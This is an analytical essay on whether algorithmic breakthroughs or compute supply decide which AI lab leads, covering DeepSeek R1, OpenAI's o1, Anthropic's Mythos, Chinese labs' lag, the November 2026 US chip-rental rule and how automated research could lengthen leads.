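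When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it was still behind OpenAI. R1 scored about 3 points below o1 on the ECI and came out four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. Many investors nevertheless saw R1 as the breakthrough that leading labs should fear, and its release wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks, according to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026).

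Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied that month, in the essay that also described labs' compute multipliers. He argued that DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on, fit the existing trend of falling costs. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. American models from a year earlier were also better than V3, perhaps by the equivalent of twice the compute, so a training cost eight times lower than theirs would have been on trend. The new development, he wrote, was that a Chinese company had demonstrated the expected saving first.

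Amodei runs a competitor and used the essay to argue for stricter export controls, so he had an interest in making DeepSeek look unexceptional. His calculation also relies on a rate of improvement that outsiders can't check. Later measurements mostly support his conclusion, because Chinese models stayed months behind the frontier throughout 2025. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO were real contributions, but the episode is better evidence that followers keep pace with a leader than that they overtake it.

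OpenAI's o1 is the best evidence for the breakthrough claim. When OpenAI released the preview in September 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-4o on the ECI and perhaps slightly ahead. By December, the full o1 led Anthropic's best model by more than 8 points. Anthropic came within a point of o1 in February 2025, when it released its own reasoning model. In this case, a discovery changed the order without a comparable increase in training compute. However, Anthropic's earlier lead was smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so OpenAI had very little lead to overcome.

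Anthropic's advance in 2026 is harder to explain. scaling01 estimates that Mythos Preview would have scored 161 on the ECI at its April launch, about 3 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro a month earlier. Anthropic's highest score was rising by 25 points a year with Mythos included and by 18 without it, compared with 14 for OpenAI.

Anthropic's focus on coding agents was probably part of the reason. Cloutier and colleagues point out that it concentrated on them in 2024 and 2025 and never competed hard for the top of the reasoning leaderboards. In their view, OpenAI's agent software was crude by comparison, and OpenAI was pursuing side projects such as web browsers. Coding agents then turned out to be useful for AI research too, and METR credits AI with most of the later increase in Anthropic's pace.

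Scale may also have contributed. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has 10 trillion parameters. METR's findings about Anthropic's pace don't show how much compute Mythos took, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so an important secret discovery remains possible. But the public evidence fits at least as well with Anthropic having chosen a good product and then become more productive at research.

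Google had fallen behind again by August 2026, when TechCentral's *Inside Google's frantic push to close the AI gap* described it as playing catch-up to Mythos and OpenAI's latest models. Eleven weeks later, on 28 October, Gemini 4 Carbon, then available only to selected users, took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, scoring nine points above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Argon.

That lead was brief too. On 18 November Artificial Analysis ranked Google's next release, Gemini 4 Neon, third, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Google hadn't held the ECI record in between, because the record passed from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to Fable 5.2. A nine-point rise could come from a new method, a larger training run, better data or some mixture. The scores alone can't show which, though Google's training logs could. Google's rivals responded within three weeks, too soon to have copied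 any new pre-training method from Carbon and trained a model with it, so they must already have been working on their improvements.

In one of these cases, a discovery clearly changed the order of the labs, and OpenAI, which made it, was already at the frontier. In the others, the better-supported explanations are a leader's mistakes, a rival's decision to use resources it already had, and differences in when companies released their models. The cases are few and the labs hide most of the relevant evidence, so breakthroughs could explain a larger share of changes in the order than these cases suggest.

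### Whether compute decides

The labs that have traded the lead all have large supplies of chips. In an April 2026 article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho argued that this is not a coincidence. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Ho asked whether better efficiency could make up for a tenfold gap.

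To displace a leader, an efficiency gain has to help the poorer lab much more than the richer one. Copying mostly doesn't, because richer labs copy too. Distillation does, but a follower can't use it to overtake. Only original research gives a poorer lab the chance to overtake, and Ho sees no strong reason to expect poorer labs to do more of it than richer ones. A shortage of chips pushes researchers towards efficiency, and a small lab may take risks that would be too expensive in a huge training run. But poorer labs can't afford as many experiments. OpenAI and Google produced the modern Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models, and both had plenty of compute.

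The measured lags fit Ho's argument. A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good software would be 7.5 to 11 months behind at the growth rates used above. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, about what one would expect if distillation and other savings made up for part of a tenfold compute shortage.

Kimi K2.5 shows how large those savings can be. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained it with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 1.8 points lower. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 13 points, that gap corresponds to about a 1.5-fold difference in compute, so Moonshot got roughly seven or eight times as much from each operation as OpenAI did.

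Ordinary software progress over those months would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3. That leaves a factor of 2 to 5 to be explained by distillation, good research and any tuning towards benchmarks. This substantial advantage nearly cancelled the difference in training compute with GPT-5. But by then the best American models scored nearly 154, more than 5 points above K2.5.

The strongest reply to Ho is that compute doesn't explain how the rich labs rank. GPT-5 scored higher than xAI's Grok 4, probably with far less training compute. Anthropic moved ahead in 2026 despite spending less on compute than OpenAI in 2025. The reasoning breakthrough was worth about a tenfold increase in compute but needed little extra training. A lab with a tenth of OpenAI's compute might have caught up if it had found the breakthrough first and kept it secret. Ho accepts that a breakthrough this large could undermine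 the conclusion.

Having many challengers raises the chance that one of them happens to make a breakthrough. Gul contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese labs. If 20 labs each had an independent 2% chance a year of finding a secret tenfold gain, there would be a 33% chance each year that at least one would succeed. Both numbers are hypothetical, and the labs aren't independent, since several reportedly build on DeepSeek's work. The Chinese labs also tend to publish what they find, so the American labs would soon have it too.

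The evidence so far supports a modest version of Ho's view. Compute largely determines which labs can compete for first place. Among those labs, research choices, data and execution matter more, and the lead changes often.

### The new limits on chips

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips they couldn't import by renting them in overseas data centres. In April, Ho had named cloud rental as one way for them to narrow the compute gap.

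Ahmed reports that the rule could push Chinese models up to nine months behind. The Business Times wrote in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

Slower releases lengthen the average lag even if the models are no worse. Suppose each new Moonshot model is five months behind the frontier when it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag grows from 5 months to 11 before the next model arrives, and averages 8. With a year between releases, it grows from 5 months to 17, and averages 11. China's overall lag would rise by less, because other Chinese labs would release models in between.

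The effect also depends on enforcement and on how quickly China can produce its own chips. Ho thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years but was less sure about the longer run. It is too early to see any effect of the November rule in test scores.

American supporters of such controls often want a longer lead so that US companies could slow down without falling behind. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, quotes Amodei's argument that if US companies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the required lead keeps changing because people fear that China has some hidden advantage. The arithmetic above gives that fear some basis, because at 12-fold growth a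 secret tenfold discovery would more than erase a seven-month lead. But no compute-poor lab is publicly known to have made such a discovery, and if the possibility were reason enough never to slow down, no realistic lead would be long enough.

### If AI does more of the research

Automated research could make leads longer and more valuable. The leading lab has the best AI systems for doing research before anyone else, and a lab with more chips can run more of them. Ho expects this to widen the gap between rich and poor labs within a few years, even if the difference in compute stays the same. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes a similar process in the wider economy, where better AI, business adoption and reinvested profits reinforce one another until followers can't catch up.

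If every lab sped up equally, a four-month lead would stay the same length but contain more progress. Suppose two years of progress fitted into one, so that effective compute grew 1,600-fold a year instead of 40-fold. A four-month lead would then be an 11.7-fold advantage in effective compute, and a rival's secret tenfold gain would no longer overturn it.

If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow quickly. After one year, a rival still growing 40-fold a year would need 16 months to reach the leader's position at that point. To close that gap, a breakthrough would have to provide a gain of about 140×. In such a race, the leader's main danger would be a rival that automated its research earlier or better, which might depend more on organisation and chips than on a new algorithm.

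The frontier labs' public scores don't show such a gap opening yet. Anthropic's internal progress has sped up, but OpenAI's newest model still roughly matches Anthropic's. OpenAI may have sped up as well, or Anthropic may have kept its best work private. Dated scores for both companies' unreleased models would show whether the internal lead is already longer than the public one.
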